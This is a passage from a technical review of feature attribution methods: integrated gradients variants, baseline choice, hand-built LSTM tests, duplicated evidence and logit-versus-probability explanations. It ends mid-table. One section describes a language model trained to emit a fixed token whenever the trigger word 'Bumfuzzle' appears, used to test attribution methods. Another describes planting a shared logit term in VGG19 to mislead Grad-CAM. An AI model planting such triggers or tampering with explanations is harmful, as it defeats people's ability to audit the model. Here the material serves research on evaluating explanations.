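In all three networks, the full map resembles the map of the flat part more than the map of the steep part. Miglani and colleagues explain this by length: the flat part has smaller gradients, but they are added up over more of the path. Length may not be the whole explanation, since in VGG-19 the two parts are about equally long on average and the flat part still has the larger scores.

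These late gradients seem to conflict with the camera photograph, where the gradient at full brightness was close to zero. Much of the difference probably comes from the softmax, which the 2016 study included. At a score of 0.9938, the softmax multiplies the gradient of the class's own logit by about 0.006. Without the softmax, the logit's gradient isn't scaled down this way, so it can stay large in many pixels even though brightening the whole photograph barely changes the logit.

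To test whether the flat part was noise, Miglani and colleagues removed pixels in ranked order, once from the top and once from the bottom, and measured the area between the two curves of the model's output. A larger area means the ranking fits the model better. On Inception-v3, the steep part alone scored 0.284, the full map 0.249 and the flat part 0.157. They also added small random changes to each photograph and recorded the largest relative change in the map, which was 0.53 for the steep part, 0.57 for the full map and 0.67 for the flat part. The order was the same on the other two networks. Dropping the flat part improves modestly on ordinary integrated gradients, by about 14% on the ranking test and 6% on the noise test.

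### Reweighting the path

A cut at 90% is arbitrary, and Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Decision Gradients*, replaced it with a continuous weight. They multiply the gradient at each point by the rate at which the logit is changing along the path:

$$\mathrm{IDG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \partial_i f\big(\ell(\alpha)\big) \, \frac{d f(\ell(\alpha))}{d\alpha} \, d\alpha$$

Points where the logit does not change get a weight of zero. The program also takes more samples where the logit rises quickly. In one example, it placed 31 of 50 samples in the first fifth of the path, where the logit rose from 0 to 7.2.

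Walker and colleagues compared five path methods, including their own, on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, using three networks and four metrics. Their method came first in all twelve comparisons. On ResNet-101, the average class score while they blacked out the top-ranked pixels was 0.181 for integrated gradients, 0.148 for the version cut at 90% and 0.108 for their method (lower is better). When they instead restored pixels to a blurred photograph, the averages for the same three methods were 0.498, 0.535 and 0.592 (higher is better).

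They credit the weights for solving the saturation problem, but in their own breakdown the sampling accounts for a comparable share of the improvement. On the restoring test, the weights alone raised the score from 0.513 to 0.546, and the denser sampling then raised it to 0.586.

The weights also change what the scores mean, as a few small functions show. The "cut at 90%" column uses Miglani and colleagues' definition. All inputs go from 0 to 1.

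| Function | Change in output | Integrated gradients | Cut at 90% | Integrated decision gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2x$ | 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 4 |
| $1 - e^{-5x}$ | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.894 | 2.5 |
| $-x$ | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| $x_1 - x_2$ | 0 | 1 and −1 | undefined | 0 and 0 |

Walker and colleagues state that their scores satisfy completeness as long as the output never falls along the path. This is not true of their formula, which gives 4 for $2x$ even though the output rises by only 2. For $-x$ the gradient and the weight are both negative, so an input that lowers the output gets a positive score, which a user could mistake for evidence for the class.

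The last row most seriously challenges the idea that a flat path contains only noise. Removing $x_1$ lowers the output by 1 and removing $x_2$ raises it by 1, so scores of 1 and −1 describe the function correctly. But the two inputs cancel along the path, so the output is flat and the reweighted map is blank. The deletion results suggest that the late gradients on ImageNet are mostly noise. However, a detector that weighs traces of editing against signs of authenticity could have a flat path because the two kinds of evidence cancel.

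### Rerouting the path

*IG²* (Zhuo and Ge, 2024) changes both the path and the baseline. The method picks a reference photograph from another class, then alters the original in small steps to bring its activations in the network's second-to-last layer closer to those of the reference. The final altered photograph is the baseline, and the steps in reverse form the path. Each step follows a direction in which these activations change quickly, so the path leaves the flat region sooner than a straight line does.

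They illustrate the benefit with $y = \max(x_1, x_2 - 1)$ at the point (3, 3). On the straight line from (0, 0), $x_1$ is always larger than $x_2 - 1$, so integrated gradients assigns $x_2$ zero attribution, even though $x_2$ would hold the output at 2 if $x_1$ dropped to 0. The Shapley values from the same baseline are 2 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$. The new path ends at (0, 1) instead of (0, 0) and passes through points where $x_2$ affects the output, so $x_2$ gets some credit.

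In their ImageNet tests, the method scored 0.656 on restoring pixels (higher is better), against 0.476 for integrated gradients from a black image, and 0.115 on removing pixels (lower is better), against 0.205. At least part of that gain comes from the baseline, since expected gradients, which keeps the straight line but averages over baselines drawn from the data, scored 0.116 on the removal test. It scored only 0.557 on the restoration test.

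### Path methods in 2025 and 2026

Later comparisons have cast doubt on the idea that one path is best. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested ten methods on three image collections. Their method separates the difference between the baseline and the photograph into layers, from broad shapes to fine texture, and adds the broad shapes first. The table gives results on Inception-v3 as the score from restoring pixels minus the score from removing them.

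| Method | Pets | Flowers | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.344 | 0.255 | 0.192 |
| Guided IG (moves the pixels with the smallest gradients first) | 0.359 | 0.261 | 0.303 |
| IG² | 0.427 | 0.082 | 0.257 |
| Blur IG (path from a blurred to a sharp photograph) | 0.525 | 0.256 | 0.347 |
| Spectral integrated gradients | 0.533 | 0.282 | 0.378 |

IG² beats ordinary integrated gradients on pets and ImageNet but falls far below it on flowers. On ImageNet it also loses to Guided IG, which it beat in Zhuo and Ge's own tests. Kim and colleagues used random references for IG², and the metrics differ in detail, so the two sets of results are not strictly comparable. Still, a method's lead on one data set may not carry over to another. The spectral method itself loses to Blur IG on pets when the network is ResNet-18.

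Researchers also disagree about where the noise comes from. Miglani and colleagues trace it to the part of the path after the logit has risen. Kim and colleagues attribute it to the straight-line path, which adds fine texture from the first step and can cause erratic gradients before the object is recognisable. Both explanations could be true. Kim and colleagues also caution that although their own path is optimal in a mathematical sense, this does not prove that the resulting map is faithful to the model.

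Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, returned to reweighting. At each step $k$ of the path, they take the change in output $\delta f^{(k)}$ and divide it among the pixels:

$$\phi_i = \sum_k w_i^{(k)} \, \delta f^{(k)}, \qquad w_i^{(k)} = \frac{\exp\big((g_i^{(k)})^2 / \tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((g_j^{(k)})^2 / \tau\big)}$$

Here $g_i^{(k)}$ is the gradient for pixel $i$, and the constant $\tau$ controls how evenly the shares are spread. The shares at each step add up to 1, so the scores still add up to the total change in output. A step that doesn't change the output contributes nothing. But no share can be negative, so when the output rises on a step, even a pixel that was lowering it gets a positive score. The map for $x_1 - x_2$ is blank again.

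The new method led the best rival by only 0.44% on average across six ImageNet networks and three tests based on restoring or removing pixels. Its lead was about 28% on tests of how well the map matched the object's outline. For stability under small changes to the photograph, Myana and colleagues report a 55-fold improvement over the next-best method. Some of that improvement probably reflects the size of the map's values, since the advantage on ResNet-101 is more than 100-fold on a measure that does not adjust for their size but about 12-fold on one that divides by it. Myana and colleagues note that a stable, low-noise map is not necessarily faithful.

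Recent methods produce cleaner maps than integrated gradients did in 2016, but it is much less certain that they describe the model better. The tests also all use classifiers with dozens or hundreds of classes, which is a favourable condition because such a classifier will usually give a black image a low score for the class in question.

### When the baseline gets the same score

Integrated gradients corrects for saturation only if the output at the baseline differs from the output at the input, however far apart the two are. Suppose the baseline for $1 - e^{-5x}$ were 0.8 instead of 0. The path from 0.8 to 1 lies entirely on the plateau, and integrated gradients gives the input a score of 0.012. The method averages the slopes correctly, but the output barely changes along the path.

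Such a baseline is harder to find for a detector with two classes, because the detector must assign a black image to one of them. If the black image gets the same logit as the photograph, the scores add up to zero, so the map is either blank or full of scores that cancel. The cut at 90% also fails, since there is no overall rise to take 90% of. It fails too when the photograph's logit is lower than the baseline's, because the definition then places the cut at the start of the path, as for $-x$ in the table of functions, and the map of the steep part is blank. Explaining the negative of the logit would fix this last case.

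In the 2016 study, one of the language model's curves started well above zero. The model was predicting the placeholder for words outside its vocabulary, and it assigned that placeholder a sizeable probability even when all the word vectors were scaled to zero. Integrated gradients could divide up only the difference from that starting probability.

*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) makes the requirement explicit for medical images. A baseline has "basic missingness" if its score for the explained class is close to zero. The stricter "semantic missingness" also requires the baseline to be a plausible image close to the original. An all-black image can meet the basic definition but not the stricter one, because no patient could have such a scan.

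Another problem with black baselines is that they give no credit to black pixels, because the factor $x_i - x'_i$ in the formula is zero for those pixels. Zhuo and Ge give the example of a Doberman, a mostly black dog, whose coat gets no credit for the label "Doberman". A white baseline would likewise give no credit to white pixels.

One common response is to average over many baselines. *FRInGe* (2026), which reviews this work, warns that different baselines can give qualitatively different explanations, and *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) also treats a single baseline as fragile. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) goes further and follows the model's expected output as information about the image is gradually revealed. Averaging makes a map less dependent on one arbitrary choice, but the scores then add up to the photograph's output minus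 the average output of the baselines. If the detector gives nearly all the baselines the same logit as the photograph, that total is still close to zero.

The other response is to choose a baseline that flips the decision, as IG² does. This supplies the missing difference, but Zhuo and Ge describe their maps as showing which features led the model to one prediction rather than another. As in the four-patch example with a fake photograph as the baseline, that is a narrower question than why the detector called a photograph real.

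The attribution also depends on the baseline. When Zhuo and Ge explained a handwritten 5 against a 3, a 6 and a 9, their method highlighted different strokes each time, as it should. The baseline may be hard to interpret, since the search that produces it closely resembles an adversarial attack, which changes an input to fool a network. Zhuo and Ge argue that their baselines stay close to real data but do not regard them as standard counterfactual examples.

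A detector that gives nearly every image the same verdict also leaves few reference images to choose from. One detector labelled 96 of 100 edited photographs real, so the moderator could use only the other four from that set as examples of a "fake" verdict.

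## Two tests with known answers: hand-built networks and duplicated evidence

The ImageNet tests of path methods scored maps by deleting or restoring pixels, because nobody knows which pixels Inception uses. In *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, Yiding Hao avoided this problem by setting every weight of four small LSTMs (long short-term memory networks) by hand. An LSTM reads a sequence one symbol at a time and keeps a running memory, with gates that control what enters the memory and what stays in it. Hao's 2020 networks are far simpler than current models, but anyone can work out from the weights what each symbol does.

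### A network that counts letters

One task is to decide whether a string of the letters a, b, c and d contains ab, bc, cd or dc. The two letters need not be adjacent, so acb contains ab.

Hao's counter-based network solves this with seven counters. Four count how often each letter has appeared, and the other three count the bs, cs and ds that complete a pair with an earlier letter. After aaabbc the counters stand at 3, 2, 1, 0, 2, 1 and 0, each multiplied by a step size $v$. The network computes the score for "yes" by applying tanh, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, to each of the last three counters and adding the results. The score for "no" is a constant.

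Two settings control saturation. The first, $u$, sets the step size through $v = \tanh(u)$. Once $u$ reaches about 4, $v$ is nearly 1 and small changes in the input hardly affect it. The second, $m$, controls the gates. An open gate has the value $\sigma(m)$, which approaches 1 as $m$ grows. At Hao's usual setting of $m = 50$, a computer rounds it to exactly 1.

### Gradient maps as u rises

Hao explained the "yes" score for the string accb at eight values of $u$ between 0.6 and 64. The a and the b form the pair, so both should get credit and the two cs should get none. The score of the a fell and that of the b rose as $u$ increased, whether the method was the plain gradient, gradient times input or integrated gradients. At $u = 8$ the map from gradient times input was all zeros, although the network still classified the string correctly. Integrated gradients gave nonzero scores even at $u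 = 64$.

(Hao describes the eight networks as identical classifiers, but the one with $u = 0.6$ gets this string wrong. Its "yes" score is 0.151, and the formula for the constant "no" score gives about 0.25.)

The slope of a counter at a letter that is present is $u(1 - v^2)$, and after the final squashing the b's score at $u = 8$ is about 0.0000015. Hao's main table of heatmaps shows a map as zeros when every score is within 0.00001 of zero, so the scores in this map were probably tiny rather than exactly zero. Above $u \approx 9$, a program using 32-bit numbers rounds $v$ to exactly 1, which makes the scores exactly zero.

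The plain gradient map was not blank at $u = 8$, but it was unhelpful because it gave the b a high score for a letter that is not in the string. The network receives each letter as four numbers, 1 for the letter present and 0 for the other three, and the map adds up the slopes for all four. At the position of the b, the number for d is 0, where tanh is steep, and a d there would complete the pair cd, so the slope for d raises the b's score. Gradient times input multiplies that slope by zero, which removes it.

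Integrated gradients had a different problem. Its maps for $u = 8$, 16 and 64 looked clearly different, even though the step sizes of the three networks differ by less than 0.001. Hao saw this as a practical failure of implementation invariance, the principle that two networks computing the same function should get the same map. Judging from the weights, the cause was probably numerical. Raising $u$ only compresses the network's response into an earlier part of the path, and for any $u$ above about 4, the exact integral gives roughly 0.50 to the a and 0.26 to the b. But at $u = 64$, nearly the whole response falls within the first 5% of the path. A program that takes 50 equal steps, with its first sample at 2%, misses the point where the a opens a gate for the b. It gives almost nothing to the a and 0.19 to the b. The completeness check would catch this error, because the scores add up to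 0.19 while the output rose by 0.76.

A similar error probably explains another of Hao's results, in which all three gradient methods returned only zeros for a separate network that predicts the next closing bracket. Correctly computed integrated gradients cannot all be zero when the input and baseline get different scores. If the last open bracket is round, this network's score for ")" is about 0.76, while the all-zero baseline scores 0.

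### Relevance propagation and the vanishing counter

Hao tested layer-wise relevance propagation on a simpler task, deciding whether a string of a's and b's contains more a's than b's. The network has one counter, which goes up by $v$ at each a and down by $v$ at each b. Relevance propagation assigned zero relevance to any opening stretch that contained equal numbers of a's and b's.

The string aba shows why. The counter goes from $v$ to 0 and back to $v$. The method works backwards and divides the final counter's relevance between the last a and the counter's previous value, in proportion to their contributions. The previous value was 0, so the first two letters receive no relevance. Yet the first a matters, because replacing it with an empty input lowers the score from 0.43 to 0.

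Hao proposed this as a hypothesis and tested it by lowering $m$, which makes the gates leak a little, so the counter does not return exactly to 0. The test used 1,000 random strings, each with at least one balanced stretch. "Blank" in the table refers to those stretches, not necessarily the whole map.

| $m$ | Average counter value when it should be 0 | Accuracy | Strings with blank stretches |
|---|---|---|---|
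| 4 | −0.00874 | 90.1% | 0.2% |
| 5 | −0.00348 | 96.1% | 2.2% |
| 6 | −0.00132 | 99.8% | 6.5% |
| 7 | −0.00049 | 100.0% | 22.0% |
| 8 | −0.00018 | 100.0% | 42.1% |
| 10 | −0.000025 | 100.0% | 92.3% |
| 12 | −0.0000033 | 100.0% | 99.8% |

Leaky gates cause counting errors, so accuracy is lowest at $m = 4$. As the gates become more reliable, the network makes fewer mistakes, but the method misses more of the explanation.

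None of the counter values in the table is exactly zero, so rounding in the counter cannot fully explain the loss of relevance. The method also adds a constant, here 0.001, to its denominators to avoid division by zero. For a leftover counter value $c$, this constant multiplies the relevance of the letters in the balanced stretch by $|c| / (|c| + 0.001)$, which is about 0.90 at $m = 4$, 0.15 at $m = 8$ and 0.003 at $m = 12$. Most of the relevance is therefore lost well before the counter reaches zero. At $m = 50$ the counter does return to zero, and no relevance gets through, whatever constant is used.

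### The same answers from a different network

Hao built a second network for the letter-pair task. It tracks a current state and the latest letter instead of counting, but gives the same answers as the counter network. In each of 100 strings containing a pair, Hao deleted the highest-scoring letter, recomputed the map and repeated this until no pair was left. The table shows the average percentage of the string deleted, so lower is better.

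| Order of deletion | Counter network | State network |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 47.5 | 94.9 |
| Occlusion | 61.8 | 52.6 |
| Relevance propagation | 64.3 | 96.0 |
| Gradient times input | 65.7 | 96.0 |
| Plain gradient | 97.8 | 96.0 |
| Random | 96.1 | 96.1 |
| Best possible | 42.7 | 42.7 |

Deleting a letter leaves a valid string, so this test avoids the usual objection to deletion. On the state network, every method except occlusion did about as badly as random deletion. The plain gradient, gradient times input and relevance propagation gave a score only to the last letter. Most attribution maps of a model can therefore be useless even when the model is accurate and we know exactly how it responds to its input.

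Occlusion has its own weakness, which appears in the string *aacb*. Either *a* can form a pair with the *b*, so removing just one *a* changes nothing. In the counter network, occlusion therefore gave each *a* a score of zero.

### Evidence that appears twice

The function $y = \min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ at the point (1, 1) has the same structure and is another way of writing the earlier two-part plateau, where occlusion gave both parts zero and Shapley values gave each 1/2. Each part gets 1/2 because it raises the output by 1 when it comes first, which happens in half of the orders, and adds nothing when it comes second.

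When $n$ parts are each sufficient, every part gets $1/n$, and a user could remove all but one without any change. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports this effect in teams of language-model agents. When each agent had an identical clone, the credit measured by removing one agent at a time collapsed, because the clone still did the missing agent's work.

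Practical tools may not reproduce the equal split. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) warns that SHAP and related methods can give unequal scores to perfectly redundant features. Sampling alone can cause this, because a program that tries ten random orders of two such features will split the credit exactly evenly only about a quarter of the time.

An equal split is also not always right. *Null importance* (2026) tests attribution methods on synthetic data with a redundant pair of inputs, either of which could be dropped without losing information. The pair is duplicated evidence for a model only if the model can use either input. If the function being explained depends on only one of them, that input should get all the credit.

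### Two sufficient patches in a trained network

Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022), in *Do Explanations Explain?*, created duplicated evidence for a network trained on ImageNet. They started with an image of random noise and adjusted the pixels in two patches while keeping the network's weights fixed. Each patch alone had to raise the score $\Phi$ for a chosen class to a set value. They also penalised any change from adding the first patch to an image that already had the second,

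$$\big(\Phi(\text{both}) - \Phi(\text{second only})\big)^2,$$

and used the matching penalty for the second patch. The finished patches were therefore each sufficient, and a fair map should credit both equally.

For each method, they added up the scores inside each patch and calculated the correlation between the two totals across images, treating a higher correlation as better. In a companion experiment, they paired a useful patch with one designed to have no effect on the class and measured how much credit the useless patch received, with less credit being better.

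| Method | Two sufficient patches (correlation) | Credit to the useless patch |
|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation (a modified gradient) | 0.703 | 0.704 |
| Plain gradient | 0.310 | 0.835 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.243 | 0.135 |
| DeepSHAP (estimates Shapley values in a backward pass) | 0.221 | 1.03 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.212 | 0.534 |
| FullGrad | −0.130 | 1.00 |
| Information bottleneck (adds noise to hidden features and keeps the smallest predictive region) | −0.223 | 0.211 |
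| Grad-CAM++ | −0.571 | 0.452 |
| Extremal perturbation (finds the smallest region that preserves the prediction) | −0.680 | 0.047 |

Extremal perturbation comes last in the first column because it looks for the smallest region that preserves the prediction. One patch is enough, so it leaves the other out. Guided backpropagation comes first, but it also gives a lot of credit to the useless patch. Khakzar and colleagues caution that some methods may highlight both sufficient patches only because they highlight everything.

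Correlation is also a poor measure of equal credit. A method that always gave the first patch ten times as much credit as the second would score 1. A method whose two totals always added up to the same amount would score −1, even if the split was never more uneven than 49 to 51. This could lower the scores of methods with completeness in particular, since the patches were designed to produce a fixed output. The sample images are stronger evidence about the two methods that search for a small region, since they show those methods giving one patch more credit.

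### Later benchmarks with planted evidence

*AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li, Khakzar and colleagues, 2023) returned to setting weights by hand. It first showed why planting evidence in the training data is not enough. A network trained on images with relevant objects at both the centre and the edge reached 100% accuracy while using only the objects at the edge. A benchmark that rewarded credit at the centre would have given a correct map a low score.

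The same doubt applies to tests based on grammar. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) compares newer forms of relevance propagation on sentences where a verb must agree with its subject. Grammar determines which word should matter, but the model may have relied on something else.

Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) included duplicated evidence among the hand-built networks in *XAI-Units*. One network has ten true-or-false inputs and outputs "true" if at least one input is true. They define the correct map by switching all the true inputs to false at once and dividing the change in output equally among those inputs. The output runs from −1 to 1, so with three true inputs, each should receive 2/3. The table gives the mean squared error for this network and for ordinary networks trained on the same task.

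| Method | Hand-built | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 | 0.033 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 | 0.034 |
| Shapley values, sampled | 0.010 | 0.034 |
| LIME, without a penalty | 0.064 | 0.063 |
| KernelSHAP (estimates Shapley values with a linear fit) | 0.352 | 0.180 |
| Gradient times input | 3.287 | 0.066 |

If each input is true half the time, a map of zeros would have an error of about 0.09. KernelSHAP had a larger error on both kinds of network, so a method based on Shapley values can still handle duplicates badly in practice. Gradient times input's error on the hand-built network was so large that it must have returned large wrong scores there rather than zeros.

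Integrated gradients did less well on another hand-built network, in which one input can cancel the effect of another. The cancellation pushes the gradients inside the network to zero, and neither input gets any credit. Integrated gradients had an error of 0.175, the same as gradient times input, while sampled Shapley values had an error of 0.055.

Integrated gradients also came last when Lee and colleagues tested it on a language model. They trained the model to reply with one fixed token whenever the prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle", then compared the credit given to that word with the positive credit given to the rest of the prompt. In a version trained aggressively to react to the word, removing one token at a time scored 1.000, sampled Shapley values 0.669 and integrated gradients 0.040. They note that the straight path integrated gradients takes between two words passes through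 points that correspond to no word. In a version trained more gently, which kept more of the model's ordinary ability, no method scored above 0.08. Integrated gradients was the best method on Hao's counter network, so its rank there is a poor guide to how it will do on a language model.

### Removing parts in growing sets

The moderator's detector has no hand-set weights to consult, but an evaluator can still look for duplicated evidence by removing patches from the image. The evaluator removes each patch alone, then sets of two, four, eight and so on until the whole image is gone, recording the logit each time. If the logit changes only when larger sets are removed, the saturation is local, and a method that considers joint changes, such as sampled Shapley values, may produce a better map.

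Trying every set is rarely practical, since an image with 49 patches has 1,176 pairs and 18,424 triples. Random sets are of limited help because a random set of 25 patches contains both members of a given pair only about a quarter of the time, and all three members of a given triple about an eighth of the time. Sets of patches that look alike are worth including, as are some sets that cover nearly the whole image.

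Removing everything at once is not a sufficient test either, because opposing evidence can cancel, as in the earlier example $x_1 - x_2$. If removing a set of inputs never changes the logit, whichever set is chosen, all the Shapley values are zero. Even when the logit changes, the decision may be nearly constant, as in the four-patch detector, and a better map cannot alter that.

In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) applied joint removal to questions about long documents, where a report may give a number in a chart and repeat it in the text. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, covered the place the benchmark marks as the evidence, and then covered every copy they had found.

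| Model | Correct answers tested | Still correct with the marked place covered | Still correct with all known copies covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86.2% | 31.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 76.9% | 30.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 93.8% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 25 | 76.0% | 20.0% |

For 41% to 56% of these answers, covering one place made no difference but covering all the copies made the answer wrong. Covering random lines of the same total area changed only 4% to 10% of answers, so losing text in general cannot explain the result. The samples are small, and Yuan and colleagues chose documents that contained copies. A language model did the original annotation, though two human reviewers checked part of it. Some answers stayed correct even with all the masks applied because the figure was still visible elsewhere, for example in a chart.

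They also found the split in credit that the formula predicts. ContextCite, a method that fits a linear model to randomly masked versions of a text, gave the marked passage about a third of the score it received without copies. All the copies together received about as much as a single passage normally would.

A larger mask, covering every passage that contained the same number or phrase, made the models fail at least as often as covering the annotated copies did, but it also changed 9.5% of the answers to control questions with no known copies. Yuan and colleagues then had a model check that each passage stated the same fact before covering it. This reduced the changes on control questions to 3.3% and the covered area to about a third, while keeping 78% of the effect of covering all the annotated copies.

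Removing both copies of a fact shows that an answer depends on it, but not which copy the model read. If either copy is enough, the answer stays the same when one is removed and changes when both are, whichever copy the model used.

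## Choosing the score to explain: probability, logit or difference of logits

In the four-patch detector, switching from the probability to the logit multiplied every gradient by the same number, so the patches kept the same ranking. This holds only for two classes. With three or more classes, a probability's gradient combines the gradients of all the logits, and a patch that ranks second for a class's logit can be irrelevant to its probability.

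### The gradient of a softmax probability

Taking the logarithm of the softmax turns the division into a subtraction:

$$\ln p_c = z_c - \ln \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

The gradient of the last term is a sum over the classes in which each logit's gradient has the weight $e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is $p_k$. Therefore

$$\nabla \ln p_c = \nabla z_c - \sum_k p_k \nabla z_k,$$

and because $\nabla p_c = p_c \, \nabla \ln p_c$,

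$$\nabla p_c = p_c \Big( \nabla z_c - \sum_k p_k \nabla z_k \Big).$$

The sum is the average gradient of all the logits, weighted by class probability. A patch gets credit only if it raises the logit of class $c$ by more than this average. When $p_c$ is close to 1, class $c$ dominates the average, so the two terms in the brackets nearly cancel. When $p_c$ is close to 0, they need not cancel, but the factor $p_c$ in front still makes the gradient tiny.

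The gradient of the log-probability lacks that factor. As in the two-class case, it vanishes as $p_c$ approaches 1 but not as $p_c$ approaches 0. In the latter limit, it tends towards $\nabla z_c$ minus the weighted average of the other classes' logit gradients.

### Three classes and three patches

Suppose a detector sorts photographs into "real", "edited" and "generated", and registers whether each of three patches is present (1) or removed (0):

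$$z_{\text{real}} = 7 + 3x_1 + 2x_2, \qquad z_{\text{edited}} = -3 + 2x_2 + 3x_3, \qquad z_{\text{generated}} = -2 + 2x_2$$

With every patch in place, the logits are 12, 2 and 0, and the probabilities are 0.999948, 0.000045 and 0.000006. The gradients depend heavily on which score is explained.

| Score | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of "real" | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Probability of "real" | 0.000155 | 0 | −0.000136 |
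| Log-probability of "real" | 0.000155 | 0 | −0.000136 |
| Log-probability of "edited" | −3.00 | 0 | 3.00 |
| Log odds of "real" against the rest | 3 | 0 | −2.64 |
| Logit of "real" minus logit of "edited" | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| Logit of "real" minus logit of "generated" | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Patch 2 raises all three logits by 2, so removing it changes no probability, yet it ranks second in the logit map for "real". Patch 3 doesn't change the logit of "real", so the logit map gives it no attribution. But it raises the logit of "edited", the closest rival, so it counts against "real" almost as strongly as patch 1 counts in favour.

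The probability map has the right pattern but minute values. Dividing it by $p_c(1 - p_c)$, the factor from the two-class case, gives the gradient of the log odds of class $c$ against all the other classes together:

$$\nabla \ln \frac{p_c}{1 - p_c} = \nabla z_c - \sum_{k \neq c} \frac{p_k}{1 - p_c} \nabla z_k$$

The rivals' weights add up to 1. Here they are 0.88 for "edited" and 0.12 for "generated", so patch 3 scores −2.64. The log-odds map has the same pattern as the probability map, but saturation doesn't shrink its values. A program should calculate the log odds from the logits, as $z_c - \ln \sum_{k \neq c} e^{z_k}$, because a stored probability may have been rounded to 1.

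### The argument over logits

Researchers usually explain a logit because its gradient stays usable when the softmax is saturated. This matters most for methods like Grad-CAM, which rely on the gradient at the image itself. The original Grad-CAM uses logits, but Lerma and Lucas found an implementation that uses probabilities (*Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, 2023). Two programs called Grad-CAM can therefore return different maps for the same image.

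The objection to logits is that the softmax ignores anything they have in common. Adding the same function of the input, $t(x)$, to every logit leaves all the probabilities as they were:

$$\frac{e^{z_c + t(x)}}{\sum_k e^{z_k + t(x)}} = \frac{e^{t(x)} \, e^{z_c}}{e^{t(x)} \sum_k e^{z_k}} = p_c$$

However, the gradient of each logit gains the term $\nabla t$. Patch 2 is a small example, with $t = 2x_2$. Adding another $10x_2$ to all three logits would put patch 2 at the top of every logit map without changing any prediction. Occlusion and Shapley values have the same weakness, because every difference they measure includes the change in $t$.

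Two networks that give identical probabilities can have very different logit maps. Lerma and Lucas add that training optimizes the probabilities. The usual loss for an image of class $c$ is $-\ln p_c$, and its gradient, $-\nabla p_c / p_c$, depends on that one probability. Expressing the same gradient in terms of logits requires the logits of all the classes. They therefore generally recommend explaining the probability, except for methods such as Grad-CAM that suffer from vanishing gradients. They think path methods such as integrated gradients can use the probability because the path also crosses regions where the softmax is steep.

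That last point assumes that the path reaches a steep part of the curve. If the classifier confidently assigns the baseline and the photograph to the same class, the whole path may lie on the flat end of the curve, as it did for the four-patch detector. Explaining the log odds avoids both the shared term and the flat curve.

Lerma and Lucas tried the log-probability, and with few exceptions the heatmaps looked the same as for the probability. For Grad-CAM this follows from the formula, because the two gradients at a given photograph differ only by the factor $p_c$, which disappears when software rescales the heatmap. Path methods, which add up gradients along a path, can give different maps because $p_c$ changes along the path. In their example, the choice made a visible difference only to RSI Grad-CAM, a path version of Grad-CAM.

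### A network altered to highlight one corner

Lerma and Lucas (2024), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, showed how far the shared term can distort attribution maps for a real network. They modified VGG19, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, by summing the activations in the upper left cell of its last pooling layer, multiplying the sum by 10 and adding the result to all 1,000 logits. The altered network gives the same probabilities as the original for every image.

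On the original network, Grad-CAM located a soccer ball in a photograph. On the altered one, Grad-CAM on the logit highlighted the upper left corner. It highlighted the same corner for the class "maze" and in a photograph of a dog. Grad-CAM on the probability gave the same heatmaps for both networks. Further training would not undo the change, because the added term has no effect on the loss and so receives no gradient. Lerma and Lucas suggest that someone could plant such a term in a public model to undermine confidence in it, and that nobody would notice it from the model's answers.

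Three heatmaps of a sabotaged network do not show that ordinary networks have a large shared term, and the mathematics of training gives some reason to expect a small one. For an image of class $y$, the gradient of the loss with respect to logit $k$ is $p_k$, minus 1 if $k = y$. These gradients sum to zero over the classes, so if the last layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of features, the updates to any one feature's weights do too. Plain gradient descent therefore leaves each feature's average weight across the classes at its random starting value. Weight decay, a common addition that shrinks all weights, pushes this average towards zero.

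An ordinary logit may therefore already be close to a comparison with the average class. The argument is only approximate for optimisers such as Adam, which scale each weight's update separately, and it does not apply to edited models. A user can remove the shared term by subtracting the average of all the logits before explaining one of them. In the three-class example, this gives the patches scores of 2, 0 and −1 for "real".

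### Replacing the softmax with separate yes-or-no outputs

Oh and Noh (2025), in *Beyond Softmax*, see the term shared by all classes as a flaw in all heatmaps that come from a softmax classifier. They begin with class activation mapping (CAM), the forerunner of Grad-CAM. CAM adds up the feature maps $F_i$ of the last convolutional layer, using the weights $w_{i,k}$ of class $k$ in the final layer. Adding the same $\Delta$ to the weight of feature $i$ for every class leaves the probabilities unchanged but adds $\Delta F_i$ to each class's heatmap. They call this an additive logit shift.

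Subtracting a large constant from every weight causes a separate problem, sign collapse. The probabilities again stay the same, but positive contributions turn negative and the ReLU removes them, which can empty a map that was full of positive relevance. Algebraically, this is the same shift with a negative constant.

Their remedy is to freeze the trained network and train a second classification head from scratch. The new head has the same structure as the original, but they train it as independent yes-or-no classifiers, one per class, each ending in a sigmoid. Because each image is a positive example for one class and a negative example for all the others, they give the rare positive examples a much larger weight. At test time they use the original softmax head to choose the class and the new head to produce the heatmap, from which they drop all negative weights. A shift in the score entering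 a sigmoid changes that class's probability, so the shift now affects training.

They tested the idea on photographs of 200 bird species and 196 car models. The main measure, average drop, is the percentage by which the class score falls when the photograph is multiplied by its heatmap, so that only the highlighted parts stay bright. A lower value is better. The table shows results with the original head, then the new one, for five of their ten combinations of network and method.

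| Network and method | Birds | Cars |
|---|---|---|
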